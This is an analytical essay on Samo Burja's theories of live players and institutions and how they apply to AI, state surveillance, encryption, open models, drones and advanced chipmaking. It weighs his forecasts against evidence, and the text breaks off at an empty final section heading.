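# Samo Burja on AI, State Power and Great-Power Competition

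## Burja, Bismarck Analysis and the live-player method

Samo Burja is a Slovenian writer and consultant who studies why a few institutions work very well, why most do not, and what happens to them once their builders leave. He is the founder and president of Bismarck Analysis, which sells companies, governments, philanthropists and investors research on institutions and the people who run them. The podcast Clearer Thinking lists him as a research fellow at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, and at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technology.

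Three positions associated with Burja and his firm bear on AI. The first, from his 2020 essay about the internet, is that digital technology strengthens central institutions more than individuals. The second is that advanced chipmaking depends on rare expert knowledge, and the third is that AI progress depends on elite talent and a few capable leaders. All three draw on ideas that Burja set out in *Great Founder Theory* (2018), a draft book about how individuals build the organizations that shape history.

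The firm's reports for clients are private. Its public work is Bismarck Brief, a newsletter launched in November 2021 that sends paying subscribers a study of one industry, organization or person each week. SideStack's directory entry for *Bismarck Brief* lists a price of $120 a month or $1,060 a year, with more than 24,000 free subscribers and more than 100 paying ones. A hundred annual subscriptions would bring in about $106,000, which would not cover much of the cost of producing a weekly research report. So unless the newsletter has far more than 100 paying subscribers, it is probably in large part a showcase for the firm's client work. The show notes of Razib Khan's podcast, Unsupervised Learning (2022), describe it similarly, as a taste of what clients get.

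The newsletter directory Reletter listed 246 issues of *Bismarck Brief* as of June 2026. Early titles included *The German Retreat From Nuclear Power* and *Modern Russia Can Fight And Win Land Wars*. The firm has since covered ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, and its German optics supplier Zeiss, and in 2026 it ran a series on AI. Burja signs some of this work and the firm's analysts write much of the rest, so a Brief does not necessarily reflect his own views.

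### Live players and what they inherit

Burja calls a person or tightly coordinated group a live player if they can do things they have not done before, and a dead player if they follow a script. The distinction has little to do with size or wealth, since a dead player can be enormous and very profitable as long as the script suits the circumstances. It matters when circumstances change, because past behaviour is a guide only to what a dead player will do.

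A functional institution is an organization that achieves its stated purpose, and Burja thinks few organizations do. *Functional Institutions are the Exception*, a chapter of the draft that he also posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that within any type of institution some organizations outperform the others by orders of magnitude. He wrote that existing institutions work well enough to persist because the worse ones have disappeared, not because people are good at designing them. He also thought that repairing a broken institution is much harder than founding a working one. If that is right, a government that wants a new capability should expect more from a new organization under an able founder than from reforming an old ministry.

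The third term is tradition of knowledge, meaning a body of skill and understanding that people pass to one another, much of it unwritten and hard to rebuild once lost. Burja calls a tradition living if its current holders understand the work well enough to extend it, and dead if they still have the texts and procedures but not the understanding that produced them. For example, a factory may keep every drawing of an engine after the last engineer who knew the reason for each tolerance has retired. It can go on making the engine, but it will be in trouble when a supplier changes an alloy.

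Burja combines these ideas in what he calls the succession problem. A founder has to hand over both power and skill, because an heir needs the skill to do more than follow the script and the power to change anything. Burja wrote in a forum comment that the agencies and corporations that dominate society are decades or centuries old and suffered "a notable failure of succession", after which they carried on "in an almost automated fashion".

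### The method on one case

In practice the method has four steps: find who really decides, ask whether they can act in new ways, check whether power and skill have passed to the people now in charge, and then forecast. Burja's comments on the war in Ukraine illustrate this well because he made dated predictions. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 059* (2022), which is rough and unrevised, records a conversation of 23 March 2022, four weeks after the Russian invasion. Burja did not name the steps, but most of his reasoning fits them.

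Burja thought Western public opinion had little influence on whether governments intervened. Pictures of ruined cities would make intervention easier for governments that already wanted it, but would not push reluctant ones into it, because the US State Department and Defense Department had entrenched policies of their own. Jim Rutt, the host, offered Kosovo as a counterexample, where public pressure seemed to have reversed official policy. Burja attributed companies' decisions to leave Russia to white-collar professionals, who watched one another on Twitter and so reached a consensus in days. He judged that about half of the corporate sanctions would really hurt. In Russia, he thought, the decision was Vladimir Putin's, and Putin had committed too much to stop without a symbolic victory.

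Burja expected the Russian army to repeat a method from the Chechen war, levelling cities with artillery and then taking them, which amounts to following a script rather than doing something new. He credited the Ukrainian government with agility, but chiefly in its dealings with Western institutions. He stressed that the two armies had inherited the same military tradition and differed little as institutions, so a contest of material would favour Russia.

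From this, Burja forecast that Russia would take more large pieces of eastern Ukraine and more than one city within twenty days. Kyiv would not fall within the month, but the fighting would reach it, and he expected an eventual siege. He predicted that Russia would keep the ground it occupied and that the war would end in a ceasefire that never became a treaty, with a smaller Ukraine that the West kept well armed.

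Burja's military forecast was badly wrong. The largest Russian movement in those twenty days was a retreat from the whole of the north, including the area around Kyiv, and in the autumn Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. During the conversation, Rutt had put to Burja the Institute for the Study of War's view that the Russian offensive had failed, which was much closer to what happened. Burja's political forecast was better. Western countries kept supplying arms without sending their armies to fight, and three years later there was neither a peace treaty nor a lasting ceasefire.

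Burja had noticed that the Ukrainian leadership could improvise, but his reasoning slipped when he applied this to diplomacy and treated the two armies as near copies. His own concepts would have allowed the opposite conclusion, that one branch of the Soviet military tradition had stayed alive and the other had not. The method's steps tell an analyst what to look at, but the analyst still has to judge what is there, and one case cannot show how often Burja judges well.

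### The share-price test

Bismarck Analysis offered a broader test in September 2024, when it reported that companies run by live players had gained 105% since it profiled them, compared with 25% for the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies.

This deserves some credit, because the firm named the companies before the gains came, which rules out the crudest kind of hindsight, and because picking shares is hard. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Stock-picking is fun. But the odds of winning are dismal* (2025), Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, puts the odds that a randomly chosen stock beats the market over ten years at less than one in three. A brilliant chief executive is not enough, since the share price may already reflect that brilliance. If the 105% reflects skill, the firm saw something about these leaders that the market had missed.

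One lucky pick on a short list of companies could also produce such a number, because stock returns are extremely lopsided. In the research behind W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, Bessembinder found that 86 stocks produced half of the wealth the US stock market created over about ninety years, while the bottom 96% together did no better than one-month government bills. Suppose a firm profiles ten companies, and nine gain 25%, the same as the index, while the tenth gains 825%. The average gain is 105%. Returns close to that size did occur in this period, when Nvidia's share price rose roughly eightfold between the end of 2022 and September 2024. The median return, or the full list of companies with their returns, would show whether something like this happened.

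The industries the firm likes to write about also affect how its picks compare with the market. Someone looking for leaders who do new things will end up with many technology companies. Fortune (2024) reported that the "Magnificent Seven", the largest US technology stocks, had returned over 46% a year for five years, against just over 13% for the S&P 500, which compounds to gains of about 560% and 84%. An investor who favored big technology firms and had no theory of institutions would have beaten the index by a huge margin. The fair benchmark for the firm's picks is therefore a basket of companies of similar size in the same industries.

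Choosing companies still run by their founders is an even simpler rule, and it also does well. The research company FutureSearch calculated that S&P 500 companies with a founder in charge returned 118% between January 2022 and January 2026, while the index returned about 59%. That figure probably overstates the founders' advantage, because the list dates from January 2026 and includes companies such as AppLovin and Robinhood, which joined the index only in September 2025, after most of their rise. The period also differs from Bismarck's, so the 118% return is not directly comparable with Bismarck's 105%. Still, Bismarck charges for deep research into who is a live player, and much of the benefit, if there is one, might be available to anyone who checks whether the founder still runs the company.

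The labels are the weakest part of the test. The Unsupervised Learning notes from March 2022 contrast the Google of 2000, a live player, with the Google of 2022, "arguably a dead player" that relied on search advertising and no longer transformed any industry. The next year Google merged its two main AI laboratories, its co-founder Sergey Brin came back to work on its models, and it went on to become one of the leading AI developers. Burja's scheme is hard to test because it can explain this either as a mistaken label or as a dead player revived by a returning founder. In the share-price comparison, the firm that assigned the labels also chose the companies and did the arithmetic, with no independent check. The firm could settle much of this by publishing a dated list of live and dead players in the same industries and letting somebody else compare them a few years later.

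### How much can founders explain?

Better returns would still not prove that the leaders caused them. Herbert Spencer stated an old objection to Burja's kind of history in 1873, in response to Thomas Carlyle's great-man theory: "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him." The modern version is about selection. A historian finds a successful institution with an able person at its head and credits the person. Equally able people who had worse luck, or lived in the wrong decade, built nothing that lasted, so the historian never counts them. The definition of a live player makes this worse, because the usual evidence that somebody can do new things is that they have already done some successfully. Unless an analyst applies the label beforehand, "live players change history" is close to true by definition.

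Burja has replies to parts of this. He accepts that founders need something to build with. Buteau, in *Lessons from Samo Burja*, quotes him as saying that often the most important thing is "a resource base that the founders can command". He objects that structural theories, which explain events through forces such as economics or technology, miss "a sense of human choice and construction", because somebody had to design the institution and might have designed it differently. A reader who discussed his *Great Founder Theory* post defended a similar middle position, in which broad forces shape the circumstances but the outcome still depends on who acts.

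Burja also concedes that the true theory of history would be unmanageably complex. He aims for a usable approximation, assuming that a small number of factors have disproportionately large effects. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it does not establish that these factors are people. They could equally be coal deposits or the price of computing. In the same chapter, Burja criticizes people who hold a great-man theory but fall back on technology whenever a case does not fit, because they never learn where their theory fails. This criticism applies to Burja too, since explaining success by the founder and failure by a missing resource base is much the same thing.

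Burja is less persuasive on evidence. A LessWrong reader who liked *Functional Institutions are the Exception* and agreed with much of it objected that it made many bold claims in rapid succession and supported them mostly with anecdotes and simple models. Burja answered that the essay was compressed, that the evidence was in the works it linked to, and that academic displays of diligence are easy to fake. He thinks the best argument, like the best proof, is the simplest valid one. But a reader can check a proof on the page, whereas checking whether most institutions are dysfunctional requires counting how many are.

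In their 2005 paper *Do Leaders Matter?*, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, so the timing of the change in leadership was unrelated to the state of the economy. Growth shifted after these deaths. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially where few institutions constrained the ruler, but there was no clear effect in democracies. So individuals can matter a great deal, though how much seems to depend on the structure around them. That would make a company whose founder controls the votes a better candidate for Burja's method than a ministry or a parliament.

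## Does digital technology concentrate power?

Burja writes mostly about the people who run institutions, but he argues that the internet gives large institutions an advantage whoever runs them. *The Centralized Internet Is Inevitable* (2020) appeared in Palladium Magazine five days after Twitter locked the New York Post's account for sharing a story about leaked emails that seemed to implicate Joe Biden's son in corruption. Twitter's staff treated the newspaper, which Alexander Hamilton founded, like any other user. The essay argues that the internet inevitably centralizes power, rather than freeing individuals from governments and publishers as early enthusiasts had expected.

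His argument comes down to five premises:

1. Digital networks record what people do, from their purchases to their private messages.
2. These records are useful only in bulk, for example to predict behaviour.
3. Only governments and large companies can collect and analyse records in bulk, so the records give them an advantage over individuals.
4. Governments eventually regulate whatever they can see.
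5. Software offers no escape, because it runs on hardware from a factory, and every factory stands in some government's territory.

Burja's argument depends on legibility, meaning how far an institution can read and act on records of people and their activities. He concluded that the internet "cannot be anything but a centralizing force" as long as some groups gain far more than others from what it makes visible. He used "centralization" to mean the movement of information, decisions and control towards fewer institutions.

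He did not think this made states all-powerful. He wrote that Western stories about a perfect Chinese surveillance machine reflect Western fears more than they describe China, where surveillance is "messy" because the data are patchy and the officials using them have their own incentives. He compared the Chinese state to the US federal government of the 1940s, which ran on organization and paperwork, and pointed out that the party still places liaisons in the large newspapers. He also did not think centralization was always bad. The printing press helped states standardize language and govern more directly, and few people would want to undo it. In Zona-M's *Internet centralization is inevitable, and may even be good*, Marco Fioretti, a technology writer who had long promoted decentralized services, largely accepted Burja's argument. He thought the hard problem was deciding what individuals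 should do for themselves and what they should leave to a central organization.

### Testing the premises

Networks record a great deal, but how much is partly a design choice. In 2016 a US grand jury demanded a user's data from the makers of the messaging app Signal. They could supply only the date the user opened the account and the date of the last connection, because they had built the service so that they would not know more.

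Burja's claim that records are useful only in bulk is about half right. Advertisers and statisticians need millions of them, but a single leaked email can end a career. Two months after Burja's essay, a handful of journalists from the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used phone and flight records, some of them from Russia's black market in personal data, to identify the security officers who had trailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Russia never prosecuted the officers, and Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. So individuals can sometimes get the information, but they usually lack the organization to act on it, which supports Burja's conclusion more than his premise.

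Bulk data do favour large institutions, but Squishy Computer's *Centralization is inevitable* offers another explanation for the size of internet companies, which is feedback loops. A social network with more users attracts more users, and a larger data centre can charge lower prices. The essay also describes a cycle in which a shock or an invention destroys a few of the hubs and the network starts again with many small players. TikTok's rise fits this explanation better than Burja's, because Facebook began with far more data about Western users and still lost a lot of their attention. But TikTok is also an enormous company, so its rise gave users a new hub without giving them more power.

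The premise about regulation is hard to test because of the word "eventually". Governments don't act on everything they can see. They could in principle use phone location records to fine most speeding drivers, but democratic governments don't, largely because voters would hate it. AI could strengthen or weaken enforcement. In an interview with Forethought, a research organization, the economist Sam Hammond discussed what happens when governments can enforce existing laws almost perfectly, and how attackers could overload courts and regulators the way hackers overload a website.

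The hardware premise is the strongest of the five, but it is not enough to support Burja's conclusion. A phone's processor may be designed in California and made in Taiwan, and the phone may be assembled in China. Any of those governments might interfere with it, but an Iranian protester worries mainly about Iran's government, which controls none of these places. Rival governments also have reasons to help each other's dissidents. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed the technique behind Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, and the US government has paid for much of its upkeep. Burja also wrote that the United States had mandated hardware backdoors, which overstates the law. A 1994 statute requires telephone companies to make wiretaps possible, but no US law requires a backdoor in phones and computers generally.

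### The prediction about encryption

Burja made one prediction that is easy to check. Governments would not tolerate encryption software without backdoors, he wrote, "so it won't be built".

That claim was false when he wrote it. WhatsApp had encrypted messages end to end since 2016, so only the sender's and recipient's devices could decrypt them, and by February 2020 it had two billion users. Burja had also expected convenient commercial software to beat open-source software, but WhatsApp, a commercial company, adopted Signal's open protocol and turned it on for everyone, so encryption didn't inconvenience users. Facebook made end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger in 2023.

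Governments have tried to get backdoors. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes 42 recommendations from an EU expert group, leaked in 2024, that included backdoors in encryption and the mass retention of communications data. Early in 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers in response. Britain gave up its demand for worldwide access that summer under American pressure, then reportedly issued a narrower demand for British users. In late 2025 EU governments dropped compulsory scanning of private messages from their joint position on a child-protection law. These disputes are not over, and Burja may yet prove right about Britain.

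Burja was right about China. WeChat, the country's main messaging app, has no end-to-end encryption, and in 2024 the government made Apple remove WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store. But this example also weakens the essay's argument, because the technology was the same everywhere and the result depended on the political system.

The prediction failed elsewhere partly because even governments that want to read their citizens' messages need encryption themselves to keep out foreign spies. After Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies, including systems used for wiretaps, the US cybersecurity agency advised senior officials in December 2024 to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

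Encryption doesn't hide everything. WhatsApp's owner can still see who contacts whom and when, and police can seize a phone or infect it with spyware. Burja wrote that even if hundreds of millions of people moved to private channels, the gap in information might narrow, but there was no reason to expect it to reverse. This more modest claim is much better than the one in his title.

Burja's premises show that large institutions have an advantage, which makes centralization likely but not "inevitable." To show that it is certain, he would also need to show that the governments with power over the technology all want the same thing, and that nobody can succeed with a product that keeps fewer records. Encrypted messaging counts against both. His example of the printing press also supports his argument less than it seems to. Europe was more centralized in 1750 than in 1400, as he says, but the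 press had a decentralizing effect first, and in 1550 it was helping to break the Catholic Church's hold on intellectual life.

### What Burja has said about AI

Burja applied his 2020 essay to AI in a September 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Live Players* (2024), saying that it had, unfortunately, "aged well". He was discussing a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to keep China behind, lock down its own AI laboratories and use the lead to make AI safe. Burja objected that securing American AI against China would also mean securing it against Americans. He argued that somebody would leak the secrets, and the government would then have to scrub the leak from the Western internet, perhaps using AI to find every copy.

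Burja was gloomier than in 2020, when he had hoped a well-run central institution might look after public debate. He now argued that law works because several powerful actors hold each other in check, so a closer partnership between AI companies and the government would remove one of the checks. He was willing to harden military systems but thought the commercial side had to stay open, or it would become "structurally tyrannical".

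Burja's main example was Canada, where he said people who gave $50 to the truckers' protest of 2022 lost their bank accounts. Banks did freeze more than 200 accounts, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government's use of emergency powers was unlawful. But the police said they gave the banks the names of people involved in the blockades, not a list of donors. The case is good evidence that a democracy can use financial records against protesters, but it does little to support his claim about small donors.

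Burja wrote in his 2020 essay that data can predict behaviour "with adequate analysis", and it is a natural inference that AI makes old records more dangerous, though his own point in the interview was about secrecy and the security of AI. Analysis used to be expensive. If an AI model could read a day of one person's messages for one cent, reading everybody's messages in a country of 100 million people would cost $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a large state could easily afford. Lawyers speak of "practical obscurity" when information is available in principle but takes too much work to find. The Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* covers the loss of this protection and the use of AI to seek redress.

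AI that can read documents in bulk also helps a journalist with a million leaked pages. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) presents AI as adding to the power of whoever uses it, whether they want to spread power or concentrate it. That is true, but if AI made everyone ten times as effective, the police would keep the same proportional lead over the journalist. To close that gap, AI would have to help the weaker side more.

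In discussing state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, Burja has more recently emphasized organization. In Jaffee and Burja's *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI* (June 2026), he suggested that societies able to organize people and resources well may have an enduring advantage in the AI era. This fits what he wrote about China in 2020. A state with a disciplined bureaucracy can use AI surveillance, but a disorganized one may get little from the same cameras.

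### How much does AI help autocrats?

Barez and colleagues think AI strengthens state control much more than the word "messy" suggests. They point to Sharp Eyes, a Chinese programme that connects more than 200 million cameras, and to a police platform in Xinjiang that combines data from cameras, WiFi and checkpoints to flag people as risky before they have done anything. They find similar practices in democracies. Dutch officials used a secret model to score people for welfare fraud, London's police have used live facial recognition at protests, and Amazon's doorbell-camera company had partnered with more than 1,300 American police forces.

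This shows how widely governments use such systems, but it is weaker evidence of how well the systems work. Barez and colleagues argue from examples and do not say whether AI is a main cause of the worldwide turn towards authoritarian politics. Their sources on Sharp Eyes and Xinjiang date from 2019, a year before Burja's essay, so the disagreement is about how to interpret the same systems and has little to do with newer AI. The Dutch case ended better than most, because a court in The Hague stopped the fraud model in 2020 for violating privacy rights.

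*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues the opposite. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. If the police set it low, they harass innocent people and make enemies, but raising it means they miss more real threats. Because real threats are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones even when the system is accurate. Let p be the share of people who are real threats, s the share of threats that the system catches and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are real threats is then ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). In the paper's example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

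Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. Processing power can't make dissidents less rare, but a better model can lower f. At 99.99% accuracy, the same scan would produce about 100 false alarms and ten real threats, and a small police team could check all 110 people. AI could also do some of that checking, which would ease the shortage of human reviewers that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. False alarms also restrain a government only if it cares about them, and the Chinese government evidently cared very little when it detained hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang.

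Their other arguments are better. Nobody has reliable examples of future dissidents to train a model on, and people who know what the system detects will change their slang or leave their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Better software would not have prevented that, because the officials were misusing a working system.

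Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already suspect, and separating this from prediction resolves much of the disagreement. China's cameras and health codes did not prevent the November 2022 protests against Covid controls, but the authorities later detained some participants. In Iran, street cameras used to detect women without a hijab did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The government survived through violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Burja's word "messy" describes prediction in these cases fairly well, but it understates how useful it is to a government to find people afterwards.

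Iran's rulers also needed thousands of men who were willing to shoot. The researcher Tom Davidson warned in Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson* that frontier AI could bring unprecedented concentrations of political, corporate and military power. If AI could replace soldiers and police officers, a ruler would no longer have to worry about their obedience. That would matter far more than a better list of suspects, and neither Burja's essay nor the argument about prediction errors covers it.

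### Large models and open ones

Surveillance concentrates power through records. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, describes how the scale of AI systems could also concentrate power. The hobbyists of the 1970s could hope to take computing away from IBM and the military because computers were getting smaller and cheaper. Leading AI systems, however, keep getting larger because developers improve them by adding computing power, data and electricity, and the few organizations that can afford them might capture all the value. Barak worries that power will concentrate by default, but says this is not inevitable because people and legislators can still decide how to trade efficiency and safety against individual freedom.

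Barak's argument is stronger than Burja's in one way, because a company can choose to keep fewer records, as Signal does, but nobody can train a leading model without large resources. It is weaker in another, because people can use a model without training it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Barez and colleagues note that capable ones now run on consumer hardware. They expect methods that shrink models to widen access further. A person who runs a model at home sends no questions to a company's servers, so there is no central record for a government to demand.

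Open models are a real gain for activists. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a closed model's owner can suddenly change the price or cut off access, and that sending data to a remote server is dangerous for people under a repressive government. But many open models come from companies in authoritarian countries, and outsiders can't easily check them for bias or hidden restrictions.

Open weights take power away from AI companies, but they don't necessarily give it to individuals. A secret police force can download the model too, and then no company can refuse it service. The police can also run a million copies on a whole country's records, while an activist runs one copy on a laptop. Nathan Labenz, who hosted The Cognitive Revolution, summarized Burja's view of open models as a difficult trade-off between a surveillance state if a few giants control AI and destabilized societies if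 everybody has it. A third possibility is that everybody has AI, but a surveillance state can run more of it than anyone else.

### Cheap drones

One Bismarck Brief is titled *Drone Adoption Favors Quantity Over Quality In Warfare*. If that is right, whether drones concentrate military power depends largely on who can produce them in large numbers.

*Cheap drones transform global battlefield* (Axios, 2026) presents drones as an equalizer. They helped Ukraine hold off a larger army and helped the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, disrupt world shipping. On this view, any rebel group with cash and commercial parts can slowly wear down a superpower.

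In a long war, analysts at the Hoover Institution conclude, countries need domestic industries, supply lines and an economy that can bear the cost for years. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia, by repeatedly redesigning the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, during wartime production, mastered it more thoroughly than Iran had. Ukraine reported making more than two million drones in 2024, far more than any rebel group could make. Many small users also depend on one supplier, the Chinese company DJI, which held an estimated 70–80% of the commercial drone market according to EUISS (2024), the EU's security research institute.

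Cheap drones make it easier to hurt a strong state, but not to outlast it. The Houthis could frighten shipping companies with a modest supply of drones and a lot of Iranian help, but holding a front line requires factories. Burja's premise about hardware fits drones better than encryption, because an army can't copy a drone the way it copies software.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Encryption is the clearest test of Burja's prediction. If end-to-end encrypted messaging is still legal and on by default in most large democracies in 2030, the prediction will have failed for a decade, and saying that it will "eventually" come true will no longer be much of a defence. If Britain and the EU get the backdoors they want and companies comply, the prediction will have been right but early.

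For surveillance, the timing of arrests would be useful evidence. If police arrest people with no earlier record before a protest, in numbers small enough to suggest accurate targeting, that would support Barez and colleagues. If they mostly make arrests afterwards, or sweep up thousands of bystanders, that would support Anastasopoulos and Lian. Leaked police files could show which pattern holds, as they have in Xinjiang. If payrolls also show that an autocracy has cut its security staff sharply, and it still keeps control, then AI is replacing organization, and Burja's picture of a state that runs on party discipline is out of date.

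For open models, researchers should measure the gap between the best model that runs on an ordinary computer and the best one in a data centre on politically important tasks, such as finding security flaws or searching leaked documents. A small, stable gap would favour decentralization, as long as companies keep releasing the weights. Even then, the largest users could gain most of the advantage by running millions of copies, so researchers would also have to compare what whole organizations can do with AI.

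## Why advanced chips are hard to copy, and whether China can catch up

Burja's point that software depends on factories applies strongly to AI, because only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and they all buy their most important machine from ASML. Bismarck Analysis has published briefs on ASML (free to read since 2023) and on the optics made by ASML's supplier Carl Zeiss (2025). In 2023 Bismarck concluded that every technological feat depends on at least one tradition of knowledge that is hard to replace. If so, ASML's monopoly rests on skill as well as patents and capital, and a rival with plenty of money and all the blueprints could still fail to copy its machines.

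This position allows two predictions, although the firm did not put them this way. China should not be able to catch up with money and stolen designs alone. A state that hires the right people and gives them decades might catch up, because people carry the tradition and can move. Neither Burja nor the firm appears to have published a dated forecast about Intel, Huawei, TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips) or its Chinese rival SMIC. The evidence can therefore test the general position, but not their forecasting.

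### From a design to a working chip

Nvidia designs the leading AI chips but owns no chip factories. Chip design takes a lot of experience, but engineers at many companies have it, including Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* treats Huawei's ability to design a leading phone processor as significant. The usual obstacle for Chinese designers is finding a manufacturer.

A factory prints the design onto a silicon wafer with light, layer by layer. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly kλ/NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA is the width of the cone of light that the optics collect, and k depends on the chipmaker's process. Take k = 0.3. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, which gives about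 12 nanometres. ("7-nanometre" and "5-nanometre" are names for generations of chips and no longer match any width on them.)

A chipmaker without EUV can expose the same layer several times with shifted patterns. On a 7-nanometre chip, one EUV exposure replaces three or four of these exposures, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*, and a 5-nanometre chip without EUV might take as many as 100 steps. Each step is another chance to ruin the chip. If every step spoiled 0.5% of the chips, 100 steps would leave 61% of them working, while 30 steps would leave 86%.

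An EUV machine costs about $250 million, according to Reuters' *The $250 million ASML ‘printer’ behind Nvidia’s chips* (2026). It makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and Zeiss's mirrors focus it instead of lenses. Even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after eleven reflections about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left. If each mirror reflected 65%, only 0.9% would be left, which is less than half as much.

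The mirrors are probably the best example of what the firm means. Zeiss's Peter Kürz told World of Photonics that if one of them were as large as Germany, its worst bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high. No existing instrument could check the surface of the newest generation of mirrors, so Zeiss and ASML invented one. Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production* describes a 150-ton measuring machine with vacuum chambers about five metres across. Anyone copying the mirrors would therefore have to learn the polishing and build a measuring machine that nobody sells. Even Zeiss finds it hard to speed up production. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* that the mirrors take months to make and have held up ASML's production before, though Zeiss is adding capacity and says it can meet demand.

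King's College London's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* argues that to make chips at a profit, a country needs decades of accumulated knowledge, dense networks of suppliers and a very good engineering workforce, as well as the machine. TSMC's first plant in Arizona partly supports this. In 2023 the company postponed production there by a year, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and flew in technicians from Taiwan. But by late 2024 the share of the plant's chips that worked was reportedly about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. So a company can transfer its skill overseas within a few years if it wants to.

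The last step is packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. TSMC is very good at this too. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the memory market. More firms have the skills for packaging than for the earlier steps, and Lim reported in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (2025) that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has presented it as a way around American controls.

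Some of this skill is written down. In ASML's *Our business strategy*, a support engineer describes large libraries of documents as well as weekly sessions with colleagues in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe. A thief could take the documents, but the stolen copies would start going out of date immediately, because the engineers keep learning from machines running in customers' factories.

A living tradition of knowledge was necessary to develop EUV lithography, but political access and rich customers seem to explain why ASML succeeded and Nikon and Canon did not. ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture to sell a machine that Philips had already developed, as van Duijn recounts in *ASML's founding story* (2024). ZEISS traces European work on EUV to a workshop in 1995, and the first commercial electronics made with it appeared in 2019, according to VerWey (*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet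 Lithography*, 2024). Nikon and Canon had excellent lithography engineers throughout this period, but neither ever sold an EUV machine. One reason is that the US government let ASML join a research consortium with American national laboratories but kept the Japanese companies out. Later, Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for ASML's development work.

### What money and theft achieved

China's national chip fund raised about 690 billion yuan ($95 billion) in three rounds between 2014 and 2024. SMEE, a Shanghai company, was founded in 2002 to build lithography machines. After two decades of state support, its best machine in commercial use was for 90-nanometre chips, a generation TSMC had reached in about 2004.

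Theft did not work much better. TSMC sued SMIC in 2003 for stealing trade secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in 2005. After a second case, it agreed in 2009 to pay another $200 million plus shares. A decade later, SMIC was still about four years behind TSMC.

The first prediction has held up well so far, though in recent years China has also been unable to buy the best machines. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and never received it. In TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), the industry historian attributes SMIC's lag to its dependence on Western equipment. If that is the main cause, the lag shows how much SMIC needs ASML's skill but reveals little about SMIC's own.

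### What happened when people moved

The division of Zeiss in 1945 was a rough natural experiment. The US Army took about 80 managers and scientists from Zeiss and its glassmaking partner Schott out of Jena before the Soviets took over the city. The Soviets then dismantled most of the factory. The evacuated staff rebuilt the company at Oberkochen in West Germany, where it now makes ASML's mirrors. The Soviet Union used the machinery to make a line of cameras but did not produce a competitor to Zeiss. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviets also took some specialists and West Germany was a much better place to run a business.

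Taiwan's chip industry began in a similar way in the 1970s, but with the owner's consent. RCA, an American company preparing to leave the chip business, licensed its technology to Taiwan, which sent 40 to 50 people to learn it, according to an interview in ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War*. TSMC overtook Intel in about 2018, so Taiwan took around four decades to go from learning the technology to leading the industry.

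China has had similar successes. Gerald Yin worked for the American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials before founding AMEC in Shanghai in 2004 to make etching machines, which carve the printed pattern into the wafer. In 2015 the US government dropped its export controls on one class of these machines because a Chinese company was already making comparable ones. Liang Mong-song, a former senior engineer at TSMC, took charge of research at SMIC in 2017. Liang wrote in 2020 that SMIC had gone from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre technology in three years, and that others would have needed ten or more. This work led to Huawei's Kirin 9000S, the 7-nanometre phone chip that surprised US officials in August 2023.

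So the second prediction looks right too, and "decades" may be too pessimistic for a company that can buy most of its machines abroad, as SMIC could. But hiring the right person isn't enough. In 2019 HSMC, a Wuhan start-up planning a $20 billion plant, hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research at TSMC. HSMC ran out of money within about a year and never made a chip. Burja's idea that functional institutions are rare explains this failure better than a lack of knowledge does.

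The hardest test of whether China can catch up is its current attempt to build an EUV machine. Former ASML engineers reportedly finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, using some parts from old ASML equipment. It could produce EUV light but had not made any chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

### Chinese chipmaking in late 2026

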